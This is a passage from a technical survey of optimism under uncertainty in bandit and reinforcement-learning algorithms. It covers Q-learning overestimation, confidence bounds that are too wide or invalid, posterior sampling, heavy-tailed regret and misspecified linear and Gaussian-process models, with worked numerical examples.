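In the ten-action example, a prior with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15 matches the true values. The weight w is 0.98 for the good actions and 0.02 for the bad ones. To beat the best of the good actions, a bad action would need an estimate of about 770, nearly eight standard deviations above its true value. The planner would almost never choose a bad action, so the planner's expected reward is 10, compared with 8.4 when it subtracts two standard deviations instead.

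The result depends heavily on those inputs. If the assumed standard deviation of true values is 150 instead of 15, the weight on the bad actions rises to 0.69, and the planner picks one of them 88 per cent of the time. It does equally badly with the right prior if the assumed noise on the bad actions is 10. In both cases the method is formally correct, but the planner does almost no better than greedy choice.

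Ben-Haim objects that decision makers often have no good source for these distributions. He proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option whose estimate could be off by the most, relative to its typical error, before its true value fell below that minimum. With a minimum of 0, an estimate of 12 with a typical error of 2 can be off by six times its typical error, while an estimate of 100 with a typical error of 100 can be off by only its typical error. The method requires no prior, but the decision maker must still know which estimates are noisy.

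Companies that run many similar experiments can get a prior from their own records, an approach called empirical Bayes. Researchers at Meta developed a version for online experiments, where a company tests many product changes and launches the apparent winners. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In a later version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that it reduced bias and produced more reliable intervals than existing methods in simulations and on Meta's data, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Getting a prior from past records works because new experiments resemble earlier ones, but a planner considering an action unlike any it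 has tried has no comparable record.

### The maximum in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning ran into the same bias well before Smith and Winkler named it. Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. To find that best action, it takes the maximum over its current estimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that errors averaging zero turn into a systematic overestimate at this step. If n actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by

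ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

on average, before discounting. With five actions and ε at 0.1, that is 0.067.

The next update treats this inflated value as correct and takes another maximum, so the errors build up. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.067 at every step can eventually raise a value by 0.99 × 0.067 / 0.01, or about 6.6. Thrun and Schwartz tested several kinds of function approximator on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal worth 1. In one of the less successful set-ups, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no state could be worth more than 1. Even with the most successful approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above.

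If every action were overestimated equally, the robot's choices would not change. But the bias is largest where many actions are about equally good, as in open space, and close to zero where one action is clearly best. A state with many mediocre actions can therefore look better than a state with one good action. The bias can also hide small differences in value along a long route. For a 60-step route with five actions at each step, Thrun and Schwartz calculate that, in an unfavourable case, Q-learning can be expected to fail once ε exceeds 0.0094, which is less than 1 per cent of the reward at the goal.

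Overestimation affected the small networks of 1993, and *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (2025) still describes it as pervasive in reinforcement learning. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of value estimates and uses one to choose an action and the other to evaluate it. If the two sets do not share the same errors, an error that caused an action to be chosen has less effect on the value the learner records for it.

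## Bounds that hold but are too wide

A confidence bound can meet every condition of the regret proof and still be so wide that the planner loses a lot of reward. The planner learns from its mistakes, but a wide bound makes it repeat each one more often before it stops.

### What a larger bonus costs

Take two actions whose true values differ by 0.2, and a planner with 10,000 rounds. To isolate the effect of the bonus, suppose that every sample average equals the true value exactly. The action with the higher index gets the next trial, which lowers its bonus, so the two indices stay nearly level. If the worse action ends up with n trials and the better one with the other T − n, then

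c × √(2 log T / n) − c × √(2 log T / (T − n)) = 0.2.

Solving this for n shows how often the planner takes the worse action.

| Rounds | Trials of the worse action, c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 310 | 880 | 1,440 |
| 1,000,000 | 660 | 2,490 | 5,340 |
| 100,000,000 | 920 | 3,640 | 8,140 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the planner loses 62 units of reward at c = 1, 175 at c = 2 and 288 at c = 3. Over longer horizons, the loss becomes nearly proportional to c², so tripling the bonus makes the loss nearly nine times as large. By then the planner has tried the better action so often that its bonus is close to zero, and it keeps trying the worse action until that action's bonus falls to 0.2. Because the bonus shrinks as 1/√n, a bonus that starts three times as large takes nine times as many trials to fall to 0.2.

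The loss grows more slowly over 10,000 rounds because the better action still has a sizeable bonus. At c = 3 that bonus is 0.14 at the end, so the worse action's bonus only has to fall to 0.34. With an enormous multiplier, the planner divides its trials almost equally and the loss reaches its ceiling of about 1,000, the same as choosing at random.

This example assumes the averages are exact, so it leaves out the benefit of a bonus. Real averages fluctuate, and a bonus helps keep the planner from rejecting a good action after a few unlucky samples. At c = 0.5 the planner would take the worse action only 94 times, but it would have less of this protection.

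In planning problems, too, the limit on regret can grow with the square of the bonus. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of UCB-VI with an enlarged bonus. The main term of their limit on expected regret is proportional to the quantity under the bonus's square root, divided by the smallest gap in value between a best and a worse action. Doubling the bonus therefore quadruples that term. They deliberately accept the larger term to protect against rare but very large losses.

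### How separate bounds combine

In planning, much of the excess width comes from combining bounds that are each reasonable on their own, whereas in a bandit problem the designer can see the multiplier that scales the bound and lower it.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability. Each state pays a random reward between 0 and 1 that averages 0.5, and the planner has visited each state ten times. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 95 per cent interval for one state's average reward extends 0.43 either side of the estimate. A planner that gives every state the top of its interval therefore values the action at about 0.93. But the planner has seen 1,000 rewards in all, and the same inequality applied to their overall average gives a margin of only 0.043. The separate bounds overstate the error in the overall average tenfold because chance errors in 100 independent estimates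 mostly cancel, making the typical error of their average 1/√100 that of a single estimate.

The regret proof requires all 100 intervals to hold at once. For 95 per cent confidence that they do, each margin has to grow to 0.64. The typical upper limit is then above 1, the highest possible reward, so the planner's optimistic value is about what it would have been with no data.

Osband and Van Roy describe the problem geometrically. Separate intervals for two quantities form a rectangle, and intervals for S quantities form an S-dimensional box. The combinations that are plausible given the data fill a rounder region, an ellipse, because independent estimates seldom all err in the same direction. An optimistic planner picks the corner of the box where every estimate errs upward, which is about √S times too far from the centre.

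Bounds also become too wide when margins are added over time. Independent errors of similar size at each of H steps would add up to something of order √H, but a planner that is optimistic at every step adds H full margins. Even assuming independence is too pessimistic here. Osband and Van Roy point out that if one transition eliminates all the reward left in an episode, later transitions cannot reduce it further.

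### UCRL2 and the toy decision processes

UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues introduced along with the diameter, builds such a box. For every action in every state, it sets an interval for the average reward and limits how far the true next-state probabilities can be from the observed frequencies. It then runs the usual optimistic search over models and policies, follows the chosen policy until visits to some state-action pair have doubled, and searches again.

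Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, use an equivalent limit for problems that come in episodes. The absolute errors in the next-state probabilities may add up to at most

√(14 S log(2SAmt) / n),

where n is the number of times the planner has tried the action in that state, m is the number of episodes and t is the number of steps so far.

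Osband and Van Roy tested how wide confidence bounds affect a value estimate, using a decision process with no choices. Each episode starts in the same state and moves to one of 2N other states with equal probability. Half of those states give a reward of 1 and half give 0, so the true value is 0.5. After 1,000 episodes, the average reward would normally be within about 0.03 of the true value. With the same amount of data, UCRL2's optimistic estimate rose far above 0.5 as the number of states grew.

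The formula above indicates the scale, but Osband and Van Roy's values will differ because they ran a version of UCRL2 tuned to fixed-length episodes. Shifting probability p from states with reward 0 to states with reward 1 raises a model's value by p and uses 2p of the limit. With two destination states and 1,000 episodes, p can be as high as 0.41, which gives an optimistic value of 0.91. With four destinations, the optimistic value reaches 1. With 100 destinations, the planner would need about 5.2 million episodes to bring the optimistic value within 0.05 of the truth. The plain average would need about 3,200 episodes for the same precision, even with a failure probability of one in five million.

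The value depends only on the total probability of the states with reward 1, and the error in that total doesn't grow with the number of states. The bound is a reasonable limit on the sum of the errors, which does grow.

In another test, Osband and Van Roy gave UCRL2 the true transition probabilities, so it had to learn only the rewards. Its optimistic value still became inflated as states were added, because spreading 1,000 episodes over more states leaves fewer visits to each one and so a wider reward interval. Longer episodes also inflated the value. The effect of adding states matters for the remedies because several algorithms had tightened UCRL2's limits on transitions but kept a separate interval for every state.

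These overestimates do no harm until the agent has to choose between actions. Osband and Van Roy therefore added a second action that leads to a rewarding state with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. UCRL2's regret then grew steeply with the number of states, whether the rewards or the transitions were unknown. If the bounds push the estimates for both actions close to 1, a planner has little basis for telling 0.6 from 0.5. Narrower bounds did not always help. BOLT, an algorithm that creates optimism by adding imaginary favourable data, sometimes became certain too soon and kept losing reward at the maximum rate.

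### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning applies Thompson sampling to whole models. Malcolm Strens proposed it in 2000 as a heuristic, and Osband and colleagues supplied a regret guarantee in 2013. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a prior, a probability distribution over possible models of the environment.
2. Before each episode, the planner updates this distribution with all the data collected so far.
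3. It draws one complete model at random from the updated distribution.
4. It computes the best policy for that model, as if the model were certainly true.
5. It follows that policy for the whole episode and adds the results to its data.

A randomly drawn model is very unlikely to land in the corner of the box. In the example with 100 states, it will set some rewards too high and others too low, so the action's value comes out close to 0.5. The draws follow the shape of the ellipse without anyone having to describe it. The planner still explores, because it follows each policy with the probability that the policy is the best. It keeps each draw for a whole episode, because if it drew a new model at every step, it might set off towards a distant reward and then turn back.

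Osband and colleagues compared UCRL2 with posterior sampling on RiverSwim, a standard test with six states in a row. Swimming left always succeeds and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right, against the current, often fails but leads to a much larger reward. Over 10,000 steps with a restart every 20 steps, UCRL2's regret (the reward lost relative to the optimal policy) was 1,260, and posterior sampling's was 69. Without restarts, the figures were 3,640 and 106. In randomly generated environments, UCRL2's regret was about 6 to 15 times as high as posterior sampling's. Those environments favored posterior sampling because they were drawn from its own prior, but RiverSwim was not.

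A harder test used chains of up to 100 states, in which only a policy of going right at every step earns anything on average. Osband and Van Roy measured how many episodes each algorithm needed before its average loss per episode fell to 0.1. UCRL2's regret bound predicts that this number grows as N⁵, where N is both the number of states and the length of an episode. A bound that they conjectured but had not proved predicts N³ for posterior sampling. The measurements matched both predictions closely, so doubling the chain multiplies UCRL2's learning time by about 32 and posterior sampling's by about 8.

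Osband and Van Roy tested whether the cautious constants in UCRL2's proof, rather than the shape of its confidence set, were to blame for slow learning. They multiplied the confidence widths of several algorithms by factors as small as 0.01. Narrower sets sometimes sped up learning, but learning time still grew with the size of the problem in the same way, and with the smallest factors some runs failed to converge. Shrinking a box-shaped confidence set doesn't change its shape, so an optimistic planner can still choose a corner, where several estimates are at their optimistic extremes at once.

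### A guarantee borrowed from optimism

The theoretical comparison concerns Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Suppose someone has proved that an optimistic algorithm's regret is at most f, except with probability 1/T, using a confidence set of models and the standard argument. Osband and Van Roy's theorem then gives

Bayesian regret of posterior sampling ≤ 2f + 2.

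The proof splits the loss into the same two parts as the proof for optimistic planners. The first part, the best achievable value minus the value the planner expects, is zero on average for the same reason as in Thompson sampling. The second part is the amount by which the planner overrates its policy. With high probability, the drawn model and the true model both lie in the confidence set, so each one's value for the chosen policy differs from the optimistic value by at most an amount that the original proof already bounds. The drawn model's value and the true model's value therefore differ by at most twice that amount, which gives the factor of two.

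The confidence set appears only in this proof, and the algorithm never computes it. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, had found the same relationship in bandit problems. An upper-confidence planner's performance is limited by the bounds its designer gave it, whereas the guarantee for posterior sampling can use any valid sequence of bounds, including tighter ones found later.

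Osband and Van Roy say the theorem shows that posterior sampling performs within a factor of two of such optimistic algorithms. This is too strong, because f is a proven upper bound on regret, and the optimistic algorithm's actual regret may be far below it. The theorem shows that posterior sampling's guarantee is not much worse than the optimistic algorithm's. The evidence that posterior sampling is much better comes from the experiments.

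Posterior sampling is also limited because its guarantee is an average over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that it may learn slowly in some hard environments even though it does well on average. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) explains that a proof for every environment is difficult because a single draw does not reliably lie above the true value. Some variants therefore add optimism back, for instance by taking the highest of several draws. On the chains, Osband and Van Roy found that this took more computation and made almost no difference to performance.

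The harm from a wrong prior can be limited. Russo and Van Roy show that if no environment is more than k times as likely in reality as under the planner's prior, the Bayesian regret is at most k times what it would be if the prior were right. This bound does not help if the prior rules out the true environment.

### Whether tight optimism is practical

An optimistic planner could avoid this problem by using the ellipse instead of the box, but Osband and Van Roy suspected that this would usually take too much computation. A box is easy to search because the planner can handle each state separately by adding the bonuses that Neu and Pike-Burke derive. In an ellipse, more optimism about one state leaves less room for optimism about the others, so the planner has to consider all the states and the policy together.

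Earlier researchers had shown that this kind of search can be NP-hard for linear bandits, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical optimistic algorithms use box-shaped confidence sets instead and lose a factor of √D, where D is the number of dimensions. Posterior sampling only has to find the best policy for one known model. Osband and Van Roy left open whether finite decision processes were as difficult as linear bandits.

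*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) presented the original version of UCB-VI, which does not use a confidence set of models. UCRL2 allows for errors in S next-state probabilities, but the planner needs only one number, the average value of the next state. UCB-VI bounds the error in that number directly, which removes a factor of √S from the main term of the regret bound.

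A second version also removes a factor of √H by replacing the worst-case range of future rewards in the bonus with their estimated variance. The sum of these variances over an episode cannot exceed the variance of the episode's total reward. This reflects the fact that a planner can lose the same future reward only once. When T is large, regret grows as √(HSAT), where T now counts individual steps. This matches the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Each episode takes about as much computation as planning in a known model.

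UCB-VI avoids the search problem because it never looks for the best model in a tight set. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that its optimistic values may not be the correct values of any single model. For the same reason, Osband and Van Roy's theorem cannot transfer UCB-VI's guarantee to posterior sampling. Goo and Hong prove directly that posterior sampling reaches the best possible rate in Bayesian regret, whatever the prior. UCB-VI also reaches the best rate, but its guarantee covers every environment rather than an average over the prior. Posterior sampling can also be hard to compute, since drawing exactly from the updated distribution can be difficult when the prior is complicated.

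A bound with a good rate can still be wide in a problem of ordinary size. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps per episode and 500,000 steps in all, UCB-VI's simpler bonus at 95 per cent confidence is about 750/√n, where n is the number of times the planner has tried an action in a given state. The bonus exceeds 5, the highest possible total reward in an episode, until n reaches about 22,500. If the steps were spread evenly, each of the 40 state-action pairs would get only 12,500 trials, so the planner would finish the run with its estimate for every action still at the maximum value.

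*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related weakness, the number of episodes an algorithm needs before its guarantee reaches the best rate. When the transition rules can differ from step to step, UCB-VI needs about S³AH³ episodes, or 500,000 in this small problem. Another optimistic algorithm listed in the paper needs S⁶A⁴H²⁷, or about 2 × 10²⁷. The paper's own algorithm, also optimistic, has the best rate from the first episode, apart from logarithmic factors. With 20,000 episodes, however, those factors multiply the main term of the bound by about 1,400, so the guarantee is no better than the trivial limit of 5 units per episode.

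Model-based confidence sets have also improved. In *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) gave UCRL2 variance-based confidence intervals and reduced its regret bound from DS√(AT) to √(DΓSAT), where D is the diameter and Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. With 100 states, a diameter of 25 and four possible next states, the new bound is 25 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

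Overly wide bounds are also a problem when a planner generalizes from features of states and actions instead of keeping a table. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Hu, Chen and Huang (2022) attribute part of the gap between earlier regret bounds and the best possible rate to "overly aggressive exploration" caused by oversized confidence sets. They too remove a factor of √H by using variances. Tighter bounds are harder to get right, though. Other groups found an error in how the first version of Hu and colleagues' algorithm constructed its optimistic values, and the corrected version uses a technique from one of those groups.

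## Bounds that fail to contain the true value

An optimistic planner takes longer to find the best action when its bounds are too wide, but bounds that exclude the true value can prevent it from ever finding that action. The harm depends mainly on which action has the wrong estimate and whether that estimate is too high or too low.

### Overrated and underrated actions

The regret proof requires a valid lower bound for the chosen action and a valid upper bound for the best action. If the chosen action's lower bound is above its true value, the planner has overrated that action. Taking it produces lower rewards than expected on average, so the estimate falls. If the best action's upper bound is below its true value, the planner takes other actions instead. When each action has its own estimate, the rewards from those other actions don't correct the estimate for the best action, so the mistake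 can last.

Suppose the website has only headlines B and C, with true click rates of 0.48 and 0.62, and uses KL-UCB, an optimistic algorithm with unusually tight bounds. If C has been shown several times without a click, KL-UCB sets C's upper bound to the click rate at which such a run would have probability 1/t, where t is the number of the current visitor. After 14 showings without a click, that bound is still only 0.48 when visitor 10,000 arrives. By then, the planner would have shown B to almost everyone and lost nearly 1,400 clicks. The bound rises with t, so the planner does eventually show C again, but each further showing without a click nearly doubles the time until the next one. The probability of 14 misses in a row is 0.38¹⁴, or about 1 in 760,000.

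Overrating B would cause the same loss only if B's good luck continued. To stay ahead of C after 5,000 showings, B would need a measured click rate of about 59 per cent, which is more than 15 standard deviations above its true rate.

In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) study algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible for a given family of reward distributions. They prove that large losses generally arise from bad early luck with the best action. An overrated action can cause a loss proportional to the number of rounds, T, only if the number of unusually high rewards is also proportional to T, and the probability of this falls exponentially in T. An underrated best action can cause such a loss after only about log T unusually low rewards, and the probability of that falls only as a power of T. They also show that, in runs with large regret,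 the averages for the worse actions are almost always close to their true values.

### Rewards noisier than the planner assumes

If the designer underestimates the noise, bad early luck becomes much more likely to mislead the planner. For normally distributed rewards, KL-UCB uses the index

estimate + s × √(2 log t / n),

where s² is the variance the designer assumes. This is the index from earlier sections with s in place of c and the current round t in place of T. Let v² be the true variance. For two actions, Fan and Glynn prove that the probability of regret above x falls roughly as x to the power −s²/v². This power is the tail exponent.

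The ratio comes from the probability that the best action's average falls too low. The planner neglects that action for most of the T rounds if its average after n trials is below its true value by a little more than s√(2 log T / n). The average has a standard deviation of v/√n, so this shortfall is about (s/v)√(2 log T) standard deviations for any n. A normal variable falls at least z standard deviations below its mean with probability of roughly e^(−z²/2), which here is T^(−s²/v²).

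When the assumed variance is correct, the exponent is −1. A loss of order T has a probability of about 1/T, so it adds only a constant to expected regret. Smaller losses are proportionally more likely, so each doubling in size adds about the same amount, and the total grows as log T. Any underestimate of the variance makes expected regret grow faster than this. If the true variance is double the assumed one, the exponent is −1/2, and expected regret grows about as fast as √T. Between 10,000 rounds and a million, log T grows by half, while √T grows tenfold.

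Correlated rewards have the same effect even if the designer assumes the correct variance. Suppose a fraction β of each reward's deviation from the mean carries over to the next reward from the same action. An average of many such rewards has about (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the variance of an average of independent ones. Fan and Glynn prove that the tail exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β), and their simulations suggest that it equals this bound.

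| True rewards | Tail exponent | Approximate growth of expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | −1 | log T |
| 1.5 times the assumed variance | −0.67 | T^0.33 |
| Twice the assumed variance | −0.50 | T^0.50 |
| Four times the assumed variance | −0.25 | T^0.75 |
| Correct variance, β = 0.3 | −0.54 | T^0.46 |
| Correct variance, β = 0.6 | −0.25 | T^0.75 |
| Correct variance, β = 0.9 | −0.05 | T^0.95 |

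Fan and Glynn checked these formulas by simulating two actions worth 0.1 and 0, using a planner that assumed rewards were independent and had a variance of 1. The measured exponents approached the predicted ones as the number of rounds grew. The formulas give only the rate at which the probabilities fall, so a designer can't use them to calculate how likely a large loss is in a particular run.

Binary rewards such as clicks leave a little more margin for error, because they have a positive probability of taking their lowest possible value, 0. The worst early luck is a run of zeros, which is less likely for the best action than for the runner-up. A lower limit alone is not enough, because the exponent is still −1 for rewards spread continuously between 0 and 1. Fan and Glynn work out a case in which the best action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the runner-up 70 per cent. With independent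 rewards, the tail exponent is −1.34. If the best action's success rate is instead 87.5 per cent after a success and 50 per cent after a failure, its overall rate is still 80 per cent, but the exponent rises to −0.58 and expected regret grows roughly as T^0.42. The designer's model of a single reward is exactly right in this case, and the only mistake is treating successive rewards as independent.

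These results concern specific families of distributions, such as normal or binary rewards. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes and gives upper bounds on the probability of large regret for a generalized KL-UCB. When rewards can take only finitely many values, the upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly.

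### The price of a safety margin

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore 1 + b times as much, where the designer chooses the safety margin b. For normal rewards, this means multiplying the assumed variance by 1 + b, which multiplies the bonus by √(1 + b). If the original assumptions were right, the tail exponent falls from −1 to −(1 + b). When b = 1, the probability of a loss of order T drops from about 1/T to about 1/T².

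But the margin also makes expected regret 1 + b times as high. For two actions whose values differ by 0.1, with a reward variance of 1 and a million rounds, the long-run formula gives an expected regret of about 276 without the margin and 553 with b at 1. Fan and Glynn also prove that no algorithm can get this protection with a smaller increase in regret. If an algorithm's tail exponent is −(1 + b) or lower on every problem in a class, its expected regret must grow at least 1 + b times as fast as the usual minimum.

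The margin also protects against underestimating the variance. Regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is no more than 1 + b times the assumed one. So a designer who suspects that the variance could be twice the estimate can set b to 1, which roughly doubles expected regret but avoids growth of order √T. For headlines, the index at c = 1 already contains a large margin, because it treats the variance as 1 and the variance of a click is at most 0.25. So 1 + b is 4, and the exponent is −4 or lower.

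For correlated rewards, the same reasoning suggests multiplying exploration by (1 + β)/(1 − β). Fan and Glynn prove that extra exploration preserves logarithmic regret for some correlated rewards with finitely many values. For normal rewards, they offer only simulations. Over 10,000 rounds, with β between 0 and 0.45, they multiplied exploration by 1.1 times this ratio and obtained tail exponents close to their target of −1.1.

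### Rare large rewards

Such a safety margin requires at least a rough upper limit on the noise. Past rewards may not provide one if much of an action's value comes from rare events. Suppose one action always yields a reward of 0.5. Another usually yields 0.4 but yields 200 one time in 1,000, so its average reward is about 0.6. UCB-V bases its bonus on the observed variance, which is zero for the second action until the first large reward. If the designer has assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the planner chooses the better action in only about 270 of 10,000 rounds unless a large reward appears. There is a 76 per cent chance that none appears in those 270 rounds.

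Rare large losses don't cause the same lasting mistake. An action that usually gives a high reward but occasionally loses 200 can look better than it is, but the planner then keeps taking it until a loss appears in the data. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) therefore places a condition only on the upside of the best action. If a set of rewards has total probability p, the planner may well see none of them in about 1/p trials. The condition limits how much these unseen rewards can add to the action's true mean to a constant, a, times the standard error of the rewards the planner is likely to have seen. A bonus based on the observed spread can then also cover the unseen upside.

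The action with the rare reward of 200 fails this test for every a, because its ordinary rewards don't vary. Do and Nguyen prove that any planner with a fixed exploration budget does badly in such cases. For example, suppose a planner tries any inferior action with constant rewards at most 50 log T times on average. An action that always gives 0.4 and one that occasionally gives 200 look identical until the first large reward, so the planner will often stop trying the better action within the same limit. Its regret on this problem grows at least as fast as T^0.9.

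Do and Nguyen's algorithm, VT-UCB, achieves logarithmic regret when the condition holds, but the designer has to supply a and the largest probability, q, that the condition covers. With 10,000 rounds and q at 1/4, the algorithm also has to try every action 2,073 times before it starts to choose by upper bound. Lowering q below 1 in 1,000 would make the condition cover the action with the rare payment, but the algorithm would then have to try each action more than 440,000 times first. Do and Nguyen also show that if the designer doesn't know a and q, no strategy can guarantee logarithmic regret on every problem that satisfies the condition for some a and q.

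### A model that cannot represent the values

In the examples so far, the planner keeps a separate average for each action, which would approach the true value if the planner kept trying that action. When a planner instead predicts values from a model shared across actions, its estimates can stay wrong no matter how much data it collects.

Suppose there are two actions, described by x = 0.5 and x = 1, and their true values are 0.5 and 0.4. The planner assumes that value = θ × x and learns θ from its rewards. For this model, LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear problems, uses the index

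x × (estimate of θ + β / √V),

where β now sets the width of the bound, and V is a small constant plus the sum of x² over past trials. The term in brackets is the same for both actions. As long as it is positive, the index for x = 1 is exactly twice the index for x = 0.5. The planner therefore always chooses x = 1 and loses 0.1 per round for ever.

The rewards from x = 1 average 0.4, so the estimate of θ settles at 0.4. This gives the correct prediction for the chosen action, so the data look consistent with the model. For x = 0.5, the best action, the planner predicts 0.2 when the true value is 0.5. The confidence interval narrows around 0.2, its upper bound falls below the true value, and the planner never collects the data that would reveal the error.

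Those data would not help this planner. Any mixture of trials gives an estimate of θ between 0.4 and 1, and x = 1 has the higher estimated value whenever that estimate is positive. Increasing β doesn't help either, because it raises the index for x = 1 twice as much as the index for the other action. Over a million rounds this planner loses 100,000, while a planner with a separate average for each action would lose at most about 1,100 at c = 1 if its bounds held.

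Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove a general version of this result. Any algorithm with the best possible regret rate on truly linear problems must have regret proportional to T on some nonlinear problem. Their algorithm avoids some of these losses. Its regret depends only on the number of features when the linear model is nearly right, and when the model is far from right, it does about as well as UCB with a separate average for each action, provided the errors are not concentrated in a few actions.

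The size of a model's error doesn't determine how much reward the planner loses. In the two-action example, the best compromise is θ = 0.6, which misses each true value by 0.2. If the true values were instead 0.7 for x = 0.5 and 0.8 for x = 1, the best compromise would be θ = 1, which also misses each value by 0.2. But x = 1 would then be the better action, so the planner would choose correctly in every round. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) calls the set of problems protected in this way the robust region. It proves that LinUCB keeps its usual regret rate inside that region, even when the model's errors are large.

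*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) proves that LinUCB also achieves nearly the usual √T regret rate when the model's error at each action is at most a fraction ρ of that action's gap, and ρ is at most a constant divided by √(log T). The algorithm does not need ρ as an input. The example that loses 0.1 per round is far from meeting the error condition. The best action, x = 0.5, has zero gap, so the model must have no error there. This requires θ = 1, which overestimates the value of x = 1 by 0.6, when its gap is only 0.1.

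A designer usually can't check such conditions in advance, because they depend on which action is best. A simple limit on the model's error is easier to state, but it may be too large to be useful. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies planners that try to identify good actions rather than earn reward along the way. If the allowed error exceeds a certain threshold, which is no larger than the difference between the best and worst true values, a linear model can't reduce the minimum number of trials needed. In the original example, the true values differ by only 0.1, but the limit must be at least 0.2 to include them, so the model is no better than separate averages for finding the best action. The same is true when the designer knows that the model is wrong but has no limit on its error.

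### Widening the bounds of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process predicts an action's value from the results of similar actions. It gives each prediction a standard deviation, σ(x), which is small for actions similar to those already tried. The usual optimistic algorithm, GP-UCB, chooses the action with the highest upper bound, which is the estimate plus β × σ(x). If the true function is less smooth than the model assumes, the true value may exceed this bound.

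Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, suppose that some function in the model's class is within ε of the true value for every action. Errors of up to ε in the data can then shift the Gaussian process's estimate for action x by up to ε√t × σ(x) after t rounds, if the model's noise setting is 1. Their algorithm, EC-GP-UCB, adds this amount to the bonus:

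index = estimate + (β + ε√t) × σ(x).

The extra term includes a factor of √t because a model's error, unlike noise, does not average out. For an action tried in all t rounds, σ(x) is about 1/√t, so the two cancel and the extra term stays near ε instead of shrinking to zero.

The wider bounds contain the values of the closest function in the model's class with high probability, and the usual proof then applies. But the permanent extra width adds up, and the regret bound contains a term of order

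ε × T × √γ.

Here γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the planner's observations could reveal about the unknown function. For a linear model, it grows with the number of features times log T. When ε is 0.01 and γ is 25, misspecification alone adds about 0.17 per round to Bogunovic and Krause's bound on the loss, however long the planner runs.

No algorithm can remove the dependence on εT. Bogunovic and Krause imagine a continuous range of actions that are all worth 0, except one worth ε. Observations are noise-free, and a smooth function lies within ε of the true values everywhere. Any algorithm will almost certainly receive only zeros, so it loses ε in every round. Widening the bounds also doesn't help in the two-action linear example, because σ(x) is proportional to x there. The planner still chooses x = 1 and loses 0.1 per round, which the guarantee allows because ε is 0.2.

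EC-GP-UCB also requires a known value of ε. If ε is unknown and the algorithm uses the ordinary bonus, the usual proof leaves a term that depends on σ at the best action. Taking an action reduces σ at that action, but nothing ensures that the planner's choices reduce it at the best one. The asymmetry between overrated and underrated actions therefore also appears in a model where actions share information.

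Bogunovic and Krause avoid the problem with a second algorithm that isn't optimistic. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. Within a phase, it tries the remaining action with the largest σ, whatever its estimate. At the end of the phase, it eliminates every action whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, then starts the next phase with fresh estimates. The bounds may be wrong, so it can eliminate the best action, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that a nearly optimal action always remains. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret bound is the same as EC-GP-UCB's, and the algorithm doesn't need ε.

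This elimination method requires a fixed set of actions. When the available actions change at random from round to round, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of EC-GP-UCB with different guesses for ε. They divide the rounds among the copies to keep their regret limits about equal, and drop any copy whose rewards are too low to be consistent with its limit. For a million rounds and γ = 25, this takes seven copies.

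The factor √γ remained in these guarantees until *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removed it for many common models. Part of the excess comes from using the total number of rounds, t, in every action's bonus. If actions are unrelated and one of them has had only 1 per cent of the trials, EC-GP-UCB allows an error of about 10ε for it, although the model's error there is at most ε. Maran and Szepesvári divide the action space into regions, fit a separate Gaussian process in each, and replace t in the bonus with the number of trials in the region. When a region has had enough trials for its size, the algorithm splits it into smaller regions and fits new models there.

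Apart from logarithmic factors, the misspecification term then falls to order εT, which matches the unavoidable loss. The improvement can be large for rough functions of many variables. For example, γ is around 10,000 with six input variables, a million rounds and a Matérn kernel (a standard choice for functions of limited smoothness) whose smoothness parameter is 1.5. If ε is 0.01, the old term allows a loss of about 1 per round and the new one about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

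The result requires the unknown function to become simpler, in a precise sense, on smaller regions. Matérn kernels meet this requirement, but some others do not. Maran and Szepesvári point out that the older bound can't be improved for every model, because Gaussian processes include linear models with many features, and regret in those models can grow as ε√d × T, where d is the number of features. Their algorithm also takes ε as an input, so the designer still needs a limit on the model's error, which the planner's own data may not provide.

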